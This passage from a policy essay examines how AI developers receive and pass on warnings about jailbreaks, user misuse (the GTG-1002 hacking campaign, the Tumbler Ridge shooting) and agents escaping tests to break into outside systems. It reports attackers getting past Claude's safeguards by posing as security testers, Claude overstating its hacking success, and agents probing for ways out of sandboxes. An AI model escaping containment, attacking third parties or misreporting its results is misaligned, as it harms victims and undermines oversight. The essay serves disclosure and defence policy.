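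Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She thought the government's reaction was out of line with the research, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

The administration was worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, even a jailbreak that produces something harmless is a warning, because the next one may produce something worse. The argument has some merit, but it would apply to every jailbreak of every powerful model, and Anthropic and many outside experts doubt that anyone can yet build a model that can't be jailbroken. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already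 used the jailbreak. Such use would have made this an incident and justified much greater haste, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's position on this technique, although much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic still trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

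Anthropic says that nobody has found a "universal jailbreak" for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour in a single model. Amazon's finding may still have been universal in another sense, affecting other developers' models too. Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. If the behaviour was dangerous, other developers needed to hear about it, but the published accounts don't mention anyone telling them, and the order applied only to Anthropic.

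### What holds finders back

The Fable 5 case would hardly encourage the researcher with her three forms. She might reasonably fear that an honest report will take a competitor's product away from its customers for weeks, and that people will assume her employer wanted this. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that staff there joked that their company had "snitched". People who commented on the finding also suffered for it. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration regarded a security expert whom Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat".

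She also has more ordinary worries. The terms of service for these models usually forbid customers to bypass the safeguards, which she did to find the flaw, so the developer could close her account. If her employer also buys the model for its own staff, the company could be in breach of a commercial contract. She may also be unsure whether computer misuse law covers what she did. Her company's lawyers will want time to consider that before she sends anything, and that time counts as decision delay.

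A safe harbour would remove some of this. In its simplest form, the developer promises not to suspend or sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* argues for a safe harbour on the grounds that outsiders find flaws that internal teams miss. A developer that frightens them off will hear about those flaws later, possibly from an attacker. The promise does carry some risk, because a malicious user may claim afterwards to have been doing research. Rules of conduct help, because it is fairly easy to tell someone who stopped after proving the flaw and reported it promptly from someone who did neither.

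The promise binds only the company that makes it. If a jailbreak works on three developers' models, the researcher needs a promise from each developer, and these promises would not stop a prosecutor or her own employer from acting against her. It is also doubtful that a promise written for independent academics would cover a rival's employee, whose motives the developer has some reason to question.

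Developers have opened more ways to report faults since 2025, but it is less clear that they have done much about legal protection for researchers. Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it restored the model. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for such reports around the clock, which would directly address the intake delay. Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the programme mentions a safe harbour, though the programme's terms may include one. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still called such protections "essential" and accepted that a better reporting form does not settle whether a researcher is liable.

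Rivalry between employers is harder to fix with a promise. The researcher's managers may see no reason to spend her time improving a competitor's product, and may see a reason to publicise the flaw or mention it to a customer or an official. A company can reduce the temptation by deciding in advance to report any flaw in a competitor's model to that competitor within, say, two working days, and before telling its own sales and policy staff. The researcher would also not have to argue for reporting each flaw she finds.

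### What slows recipients down

The people reading the forms have difficulties too, because many claims of jailbreaks are wrong, trivial or impossible to reproduce. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account, and any of them could claim to have jailbroken it. On 12 June, Anthropic described all the jailbreaks it had heard of so far as harmless or minor. A team that has read a hundred minor reports will expect the next one to be minor too, and may overlook the occasional serious one.

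Administration sources complained of this attitude, and one told Axios that Anthropic's first response to Amazon's report was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. If the complaint is accurate, the intake delay had ended because the report had reached people who could act on it, and the remaining dispute was over how serious the flaw was.

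Software companies have a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, but AI developers have none for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), CJS being short for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
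- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the first score is zero, the calculation stops and the result is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the vulnerability.

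By this method the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic drafted the scale just after making that argument in a dispute, so a sceptic might suspect that the scale was designed to suit Anthropic. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to rank it, and having Amazon among the partners is some protection against such bias.

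A jailbreak that a trusted finder has kept confidential may score zero for how easily attackers could learn of it, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This is correct as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that a researcher who reports confidentially may wait longer than someone who posts the same prompt on social media, which gives finders a reason to publish. A developer could counter this by giving every confidential report a fixed date for a first reply, whatever its score.

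Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures "immediately" for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids. Like OpenAI's promise after the Medicare case, this one still allows a long wait, because it takes effect only after the company has confirmed the severity.

The scale may also help with universal flaws, though this doesn't appear to be its purpose. To score a jailbreak, the recipient has to find out what other companies' models can do, as Anthropic did when it ran Amazon's tasks on models from OpenAI and others. If the recipient also tries the jailbreak on those models, it will learn which competitors have the same flaw, perhaps before they do. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but it made no similar promise to the developers whose models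 it had just tested.

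## When the danger is a person misusing the system

A developer can fix a flaw in its own model, but it has less power over a customer who uses a working model to plan a shooting or steal a company's data. Closing the customer's account takes away only one of their tools. The police, the intended victims and other AI companies the customer might turn to can do more if someone warns them.

The developer learns of the danger from its own logs of what the customer typed. It knows at once which system is involved, so there is hardly any attribution delay, although finding out who is using the account may take much longer. Deciding whether to warn others is harder than in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had to admit to something its own agent had done. Here the developer has to accuse a customer based on conversations the customer probably thought were private. The harm may also not have happened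 yet, and may never happen.

Two cases show how differently developers can handle warnings about misuse. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and O'Leary (2026), a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy.

| | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Tumbler Ridge shooting |
|---|---|---|
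| Developer notices | Mid-September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Developer closes accounts | Over the next ten days | June 2025 |
| Intended victims hear | Over the same ten days, "as appropriate" | No published sign of a warning |
| Authorities hear | Over the same ten days | After the attack on 10 February 2026 |
| Public hears | 13 November 2025 | By 21 February 2026 |

### A hacking campaign run through Claude

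GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group it believes works for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

Anthropic's decision delay was at most about ten days for the victims it warned during its investigation, roughly a third of OpenAI's in the Medicare case. The delay may have been much shorter for some victims, but Anthropic does not date the individual warnings. It also does not date the first attack, so outsiders cannot work out the detection delay. The attackers kept the campaign hidden for a while by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

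Ten days is still a long time at the speed of this campaign. In one example from the report, Claude needed two to six hours to search a victim's database and download the contents. Anthropic also found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams once it had the information it wanted. Those teams could stay inside a victim's network without Claude, so only the victim could get them out. Closing an account also shows the attackers that somebody has noticed them, and they may hurry to use whatever access they have left. A developer should therefore try to reach the victims before it closes the account, or at the same time, although it can't leave an attack running for long while it looks for contact details.

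Anthropic had good reason to check its evidence, because Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. If Anthropic had relied on the logs alone, it would have warned some organisations about break-ins that never happened. But it could have contacted organisations early, told them the claim was unconfirmed, and asked them to check their own server records.

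The phrase "as appropriate" does not make clear what Anthropic told the other two dozen or so targets, which the group had tried and apparently failed to break into. A state-backed group like this may well try again.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home, then six people at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June.

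She had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. An automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

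O'Leary explains that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so it did not consider its threshold met. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the leadership overruled them. Both accounts could be true, since a risk can be credible without being imminent. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

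Unlike the warnings about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, the Tumbler Ridge warning reached people with the authority to act, but they chose not to pass it on. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. That was at least 225 days after the ban.

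*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Officers would have had reason to take such a call seriously. *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* (Israel National News) reports that police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. But this history makes the province's claim harder to prove, since the police had more direct evidence than anything in a chat log and the attack still happened. A call from OpenAI would have given them one more chance to intervene, eight months before the attack.

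### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI's executives, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account to the police if it discovered the account now. The company had loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should shorten the intake delay, and better detection of banned users who come back. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

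The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. If the looser rule was already in force when the shooting happened, OpenAI had a closed case that met it, and apparently nobody rechecked it. When a company lowers its threshold, rechecking the accounts it recently banned for violence takes fairly little work, because staff have already read the conversations.

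In July 2026 OpenAI also began notifying parents when it closes a teenager's account for violence (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). A parent may be in danger too, and can lock away a gun the same evening. OpenAI notifies only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

### The published threshold, applied to both cases

OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 has no comparable rule and says only that the company shared information with victims "where appropriate".

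OpenAI's published wording, read literally, might still not cover the Tumbler Ridge attacker. She attacked about eight months after her account was flagged, and few people would call that imminent. OpenAI says it would now refer her, so its staff must read "imminent" more loosely than most people do, perhaps to mean that an attack could come at any time. OpenAI has not published that reading, so two careful reviewers could apply the public wording to the same chat and reach opposite decisions.

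The GTG-1002 attacks were already under way, so there was nothing to predict, but it is doubtful whether they count as the right kind of harm. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokeswoman described the test used in June 2025 as a risk of "serious physical harm to others", which stolen data would not meet. The April 2026 wording drops "physical", but it appears in a post about violence, so it may not cover data theft either.

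A developer would do better with a separate rule for break-ins. The logs usually show who the victim is and record a crime in progress, so the developer can warn the victim as soon as a break-in looks plausible, without judging anyone's state of mind. With a threat of violence, the developer may have only words to go on, and possibly no named target, so it has to judge how serious the threat is.

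It is hard to tell how OpenAI's rule works in practice. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, which would be more useful if it included the usual time between the first automated flag and the referral to the police.

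### Whether developers should report more

The case for a lower threshold is that each party knows so little. OpenAI had a few days of violent writing but didn't know that the police had been to the writer's house. The police knew about the house and the guns but not about the writing. Only OpenAI could bring this information together, because the police can't ask about a chat they have never heard of. A developer that waits until its own evidence is conclusive will often wait too long.

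Privacy is the most serious objection. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares chatbots with email and says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report on them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, adds that AI companies already hold very sensitive information, and that a duty to share it with the police would worsen existing worries about surveillance. People might also stop confiding violent thoughts to chatbots, and so lose a chance to be steered towards help.

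Supporters of more reporting can answer that the monitoring already happens. OpenAI scans conversations automatically and has people read those it flags, and its privacy policy in June 2025 already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware notes. A lower reporting threshold changes what happens after a person has read the chat. This answer works for voluntary referrals but is weaker for a legal duty to report, because a company that could be punished for missing a threat would have a reason to scan more widely and report anything doubtful.

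Referring cases in two steps would protect privacy better. The developer would first give the police a name and a one-sentence explanation, without the conversation. If the name matched earlier police visits or a firearms record, the police could ask for the conversation. In June 2025 the RCMP would probably have found a match within minutes. Being named in a police inquiry would still harm an innocent user, but the police would not have read anything the user wrote.

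The other objection is that most reports would be false alarms. OpenAI says it weighs the distress that needless police involvement causes, and lawyers for the victims' families allege that it kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. Attacks are so rare that even a good filter will mostly catch people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers are worried about 2,000 users a year, and two of them go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 2,000, 1,998 of the reports will be about people who were no danger, and armed police may go to some of their homes.

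A referral can have serious consequences even when the grounds look strong. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, a question that ChatGPT had prompted could look to investigators like the man's own idea. Once the police have good grounds to see a chat, they should see ChatGPT's replies too.

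The best reply to the worry about numbers is that specialists can sort reports before any officer is sent out, so a report need not lead to a visit. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The comparison has limits, since an abusive image is illegal in itself and a violent story usually isn't, but it suggests that a trained team could manage a few thousand reports a year. The threshold could reasonably be lowered at least enough to cover cases where the company's own reviewers recommend calling the police.

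No court has decided whether an AI developer must warn others about a dangerous user, and British Columbia's claims against OpenAI remain untested. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that a duty to warn has never been applied to an AI company.

### Where a banned user goes next

The Tumbler Ridge attacker was able to keep using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return and had her earlier conversations to compare. A rival company would have had neither her name nor any reason to look for her. According to Gulf News, the families' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI tells banned users how to resume using the service, but no court has tested that claim either.

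In its April post, OpenAI promises to ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, but it does not mention telling other developers. Anthropic notified "industry partners" about GTG-1002, but did not name them or describe what it sent. The group used Claude to direct mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it could probably have used another company's model instead. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, but thinks other leading models are probably being misused in similar ways.

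Developers also publish threat reports, which describe how people have misused their systems. Competitors can then search their own logs for the same methods. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the user could have taken the request to another chatbot that day.

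These reports come out too slowly to stop a banned user from opening an account elsewhere, which can take only minutes. Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign about seven weeks after its ten-day investigation ended. It had identified an earlier hacking case in June 2025 and reported it that August. Its next large collection, published in September 2026, covers dozens of groups, so some of those cases may have taken longer to report.

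Private sharing, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, can be much faster, but what a developer can ethically share depends on the case. A developer that finds a hacking group can send competitors the addresses of the group's servers and typical wording from its prompts. This reveals little about innocent people, so the developer could send it on the day it closes the first account. To warn about someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, it would have to send a name and a suspicion drawn from private conversations. If a reviewer mistook a crime novelist for a threat and every provider then banned her, she would lose access to all the main AI services and might never learn which company to appeal to.

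Technology companies already warn each other about individual accounts through a programme called Lantern, but only in cases of child sexual abuse. Threats of violence are much harder to define, and are better reported to the police than to a competitor. Once the police have a name, they can ask other providers whether it appears in their records. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, far fewer than the referrals OpenAI made in the following three months.

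## Channels between developers

A developer that closes a hacking group's account may want to warn its competitors before the group signs up with one of them. It currently has four ways to reach them.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can send | Does anyone answer at night? | Promised response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | Staff who know someone at the other company | Whatever their employers allow | Only if the contact picks up | None |
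| Security inbox or bug-bounty form | Anyone who accepts the terms | Mainly vulnerabilities, and jailbreaks at some companies | Anthropic has promised this for jailbreaks of its own models | At best a target in working days |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Flaws, threats to AI models, dangerous capabilities | Not published | None published |
| National cyber agency | Anyone | Reports of break-ins and vulnerabilities | Yes, at the American and Australian agencies | None published for passing a warning on to a developer |

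### Friends, inboxes and cyber agencies

A personal contact is probably the fastest of the four. People move between AI companies, so an engineer at Anthropic may well have a former colleague's number at Google. If she rings him at 2am, he will recognise her voice and won't spend a day checking that the warning is genuine. But if he works on something unrelated, he has to find a colleague with the authority to act. She may also lack permission to tell him anything. Developers where she knows nobody will not hear from her, and these are likely to be the smaller and foreign ones.

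A shared supplier can sometimes pass warnings between developers in place of a mutual contact, though few flaws involve such a supplier. The testing firm Irregular did this in July 2026, when it told its other clients about the fault in its tests.

Anyone can write to a security inbox, and the forms for outsiders to report flaws work tolerably well for people used to them. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. They gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and to OpenAI's private code, and reported this through the company's bug-bounty programme. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. The researchers had started from a weakness in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. Other companies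 that run Discourse may have needed the same warning, but a bug-bounty report goes to only one company.

The American and Australian national cyber agencies have long advertised 24-hour phone lines. An operator can take down the details of a break-in but may not know whom to call at an AI developer. After what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June, a company might also hesitate to tell any part of the American government about a flaw in a competitor's system.

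### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has the one arrangement designed for exactly these companies. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and as a first step they have tried it out among six of them: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum explains in its brief of May 2026 that anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

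- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats to the models, including the people who try to get into them or manipulate them, and the technical traces these people leave
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models clearly fits. The way OpenAI's agents got out of their test in July probably does too, because hacking and autonomy are on the list. The Tumbler Ridge attacker would not have fitted, because she was a danger to people, not to a model.

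The company that receives a report may use it only for nine listed safety and security purposes and may not give it to its sales team. The permitted uses include improving the company's safeguards and checking its own systems for the same weakness.

An urgent warning to a competitor does not fit neatly under any of the brief's three headings, which are information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A specific event triggers the warning, as with an incident report, but the warning doesn't go to an authority. It needs the speed of incident response, but the brief leaves that mainly to the affected developer's own staff and the specialists they call in. The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange, usually in anticipation of future risks. Even the permitted use that the agreement calls "incident response" is about drawing up plans in advance. The Forum does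 advise companies to test their escalation procedures and get to know outside parties before an emergency, and a company that followed this advice would find an urgent warning much easier to handle outside working hours.

It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The Forum writes that the first year's exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it has not published the number of reports, who sent them or how long they took. The secrecy is understandable, because members would share much less if they expected it to become public, but it leaves outsiders with only the Forum's own account of the improvements.

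Two events in the summer of 2026 give some indirect evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic says it began searching for break-ins by its own models two days after OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face. If OpenAI sent a private warning through the Forum on 20 July, it does not seem to have prompted an earlier search. The other event is the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The agreement already gave Amazon a channel to Anthropic and to four other developers whose models might have had the same flaw, but whether Amazon used it is not public.

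The Forum could not have helped Hugging Face, which is outside the pilot, along with xAI and many smaller developers. The Forum plans to admit more of the leading AI companies and is considering sharing some information with governments.

### SAFE, and who is missing from it

Hugging Face takes part in a newer scheme, the Open Secure AI Alliance, but OpenAI does not. The alliance began on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Eight days later it had more than 120 members and published its draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software projects, runs the alliance and is collecting comments on the draft.

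Members of SAFE would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." In the Irregular tests, several of the models attacked real companies that had the same name as a made-up one. Under this rule, a developer could not use such a mix-up as a reason not to report an attack.

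The draft asks for prompt notice to affected organisations, followed by reports within four business days, 30 days and 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of data, and the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A reluctant company could easily use those constraints to justify publishing late.

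These deadlines would have made a difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI had an internal record of the break-in by Wednesday 12 August. If the four business days ran from that record, a confidential report would have been due by Tuesday 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. SAFE would notify affected parties after analysing a report, so Services Australia might have heard from SAFE while OpenAI was still checking its facts.

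A competitor with the same flaw would gain less, because SAFE would look for failures that recur across many reports and turn them into recommendations, tests and detection rules, which takes time. The deadline of four business days can also mean nearly a week. If an engineer finds a problem on Friday afternoon, the report isn't due until the following Thursday.

The scheme does not seem to have started. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the August text as a draft meant to open a discussion. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. By October there was no public sign that SAFE had received any reports.

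Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still outside the alliance on 9 October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Models from all four broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests, so SAFE would currently have no right to reports from the companies with the most to report. Microsoft is a member, and Amazon is contributing software. Both also belong to the Forum, but its limits on how members may use what they learn would presumably stop them from simply passing its reports to SAFE.

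When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI had not joined the alliance, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. That explains little unless OpenAI is one of the applicants. Politics may be part of the reason. Weatherford said Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws, and the alliance campaigns for open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed ones. However, OpenAI and Google signed the open letter from which the alliance grew.

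### A government centre, a standards body and two hotlines

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security. Banks, power companies and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn each other of attacks. The AI centre seems a natural channel for urgent warnings between AI developers, although the plan focused mostly on operators of critical infrastructure. There is little evidence that it was carrying such warnings a year later. The Forum's brief of May 2026 does not list it among the existing channels, and in August the Linux Foundation wrote that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures in confidence.

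OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for common safety standards, but the published confirmation of the joint work came from OpenAI.

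The details are less certain, because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the likely start as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The authority would support outside testing of new models, accredit auditors, spell out how developers should keep their existing voluntary promises, and write rules for how they report safety and security incidents. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House reportedly told them to agree on standards among themselves first.

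Rules for reporting incidents could help, particularly if they specify when a developer must tell its competitors, but the reported plans do not cover this. The organisers do not expect the rules to apply to Meta or most makers of open models at the start. If SAFE and the new authority both go ahead, the industry will have two sets of reporting rules, one drafted partly by Hugging Face and the other by the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding another organisation may not solve the problem, and that companies sometimes do so in response to public concern.

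In September 2026 two hotlines also opened for AI agents to report other agents they suspect of misbehaving (Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026)). Hundreds of the agents on the message board in July did not join the attack on Hugging Face. They were potential witnesses, and they could read everything faster than any human reviewer.

A hotline for agents would at most shorten the detection delay. Agents in a sealed test cannot contact an outside hotline unless the developer leaves an opening, and agents had spent that summer looking for openings. A misbehaving agent could also file false reports about the others. Someone at the developer would still have to read each report, decide whether to believe it, and work out who outside the company needed to know.

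### Competition law

Lawyers at AI companies often raise competition law when someone proposes sharing information with a rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes "real concerns" inside the leading developers that regulators could act against them for working together. It quotes Anthropic asking for official guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

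The legal risk depends on what the companies tell each other and, even more, on what they agree to do. Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide customers between them. Telling a rival that a certain prompt gets Gemini to drop its safety rules does none of these things. But if Google and OpenAI then agreed to hold back their next models for a month, a deal between competitors would keep two products from customers, and a regulator might well object even if the reason was good. An agreement to turn away the same customer would raise similar questions, as would a warning that mentioned a launch date or a price.

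American officials made much the same distinction for ordinary hacking in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Technical details of a jailbreak or an escaped agent seem very similar to that information, though the officials did not have AI agents in mind.

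In its final weeks, the Biden administration withdrew the two agencies' 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used the inquiry to ask for a specific statement on AI safety and security.

Two FTC chairs have spoken against special treatment for AI companies. Lina Khan, then chair, said in April 2024 that there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion" for AI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, commented in September 2026, after Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would let the leading developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of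 companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, which he thought people could see as "moat digging". Some smaller rivals agree with him. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Khan's and Ferguson's objections apply to companies that set the rules of their own market together. Ferguson's concern is reasonable, because three developers that write the standards for everyone could make them expensive for a fourth to meet. But these objections are a poor reason to withhold a one-way warning about a flaw. The law can still delay a warning without forbidding it, if an engineer has to wait until Monday for a lawyer to approve the wording. A company could avoid the wait by having its lawyers approve a template in advance, with spaces for the flaw, the affected models and the evidence,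 and a short list of things to leave out, such as prices, customers and release plans.

### Trade secrets and liability

A warning can reveal more than the sender would like. A full account of the July break-in would have shown OpenAI's rivals that it had an unreleased research model and some of what that model could do. To check their own tests, the rivals needed to know only how the agents reached the internet and what traces they left behind.

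A developer can sometimes protect its competitors without warning them directly. Once OpenAI had reported the vulnerability in Artifactory, JFrog could protect every customer that used the product, possibly including OpenAI's competitors, without telling any of them about an AI agent. This works only when the fault is in a product that someone else maintains. For faults in the models, the Forum offers some protection through its legal and technical arrangements for intellectual property.

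Liability is a bigger obstacle, at least when a developer reports on its own system. A message such as "our agent entered this company's server" is an admission that a claimant may later use in court. SAFE would add to the evidence, because members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. The draft contains no formal safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the companies with the most to admit had not joined.

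SAFE's designers compare it with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but the draft lacks that system's safeguards for people who report. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA is not the regulator, and the regulator generally won't use a report to punish the pilot who sent it, except after accidents and crimes. Australia may adopt similar safeguards. The official review of the Medicare case recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. But when the government announced new AI rules on 10 November, it did not address whether officials could use a report's contents against the company that submitted it, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

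The Frontier Model Forum also worries that if a company's message to its peers triggered one of the statutory reports to governments, the company would have a reason to tell its peers less. This concern is sensible for near misses and half-understood flaws, but much less persuasive after a real break-in, which the authorities should hear about anyway.

Silence carries legal risk too. The logs show what an agent did, and internal records show when the developer learned of a weakness. If the developer tells nobody for a month and an intruder then uses the weakness, those internal records would probably help a claimant more than a prompt but slightly clumsy warning would have. Liability is a decent reason to word a warning carefully, but that needn't take weeks.

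### What a rival might do with the report

The remaining barrier is distrust. Tech.eu asked Weatherford whether alliance members would share information with their competitors. He conceded that somebody will always ask "is this the best thing for my company", and pointed to the number of companies that had joined. The number is impressive, but a company risks much less by joining than by telling a competitor about an embarrassing failure.

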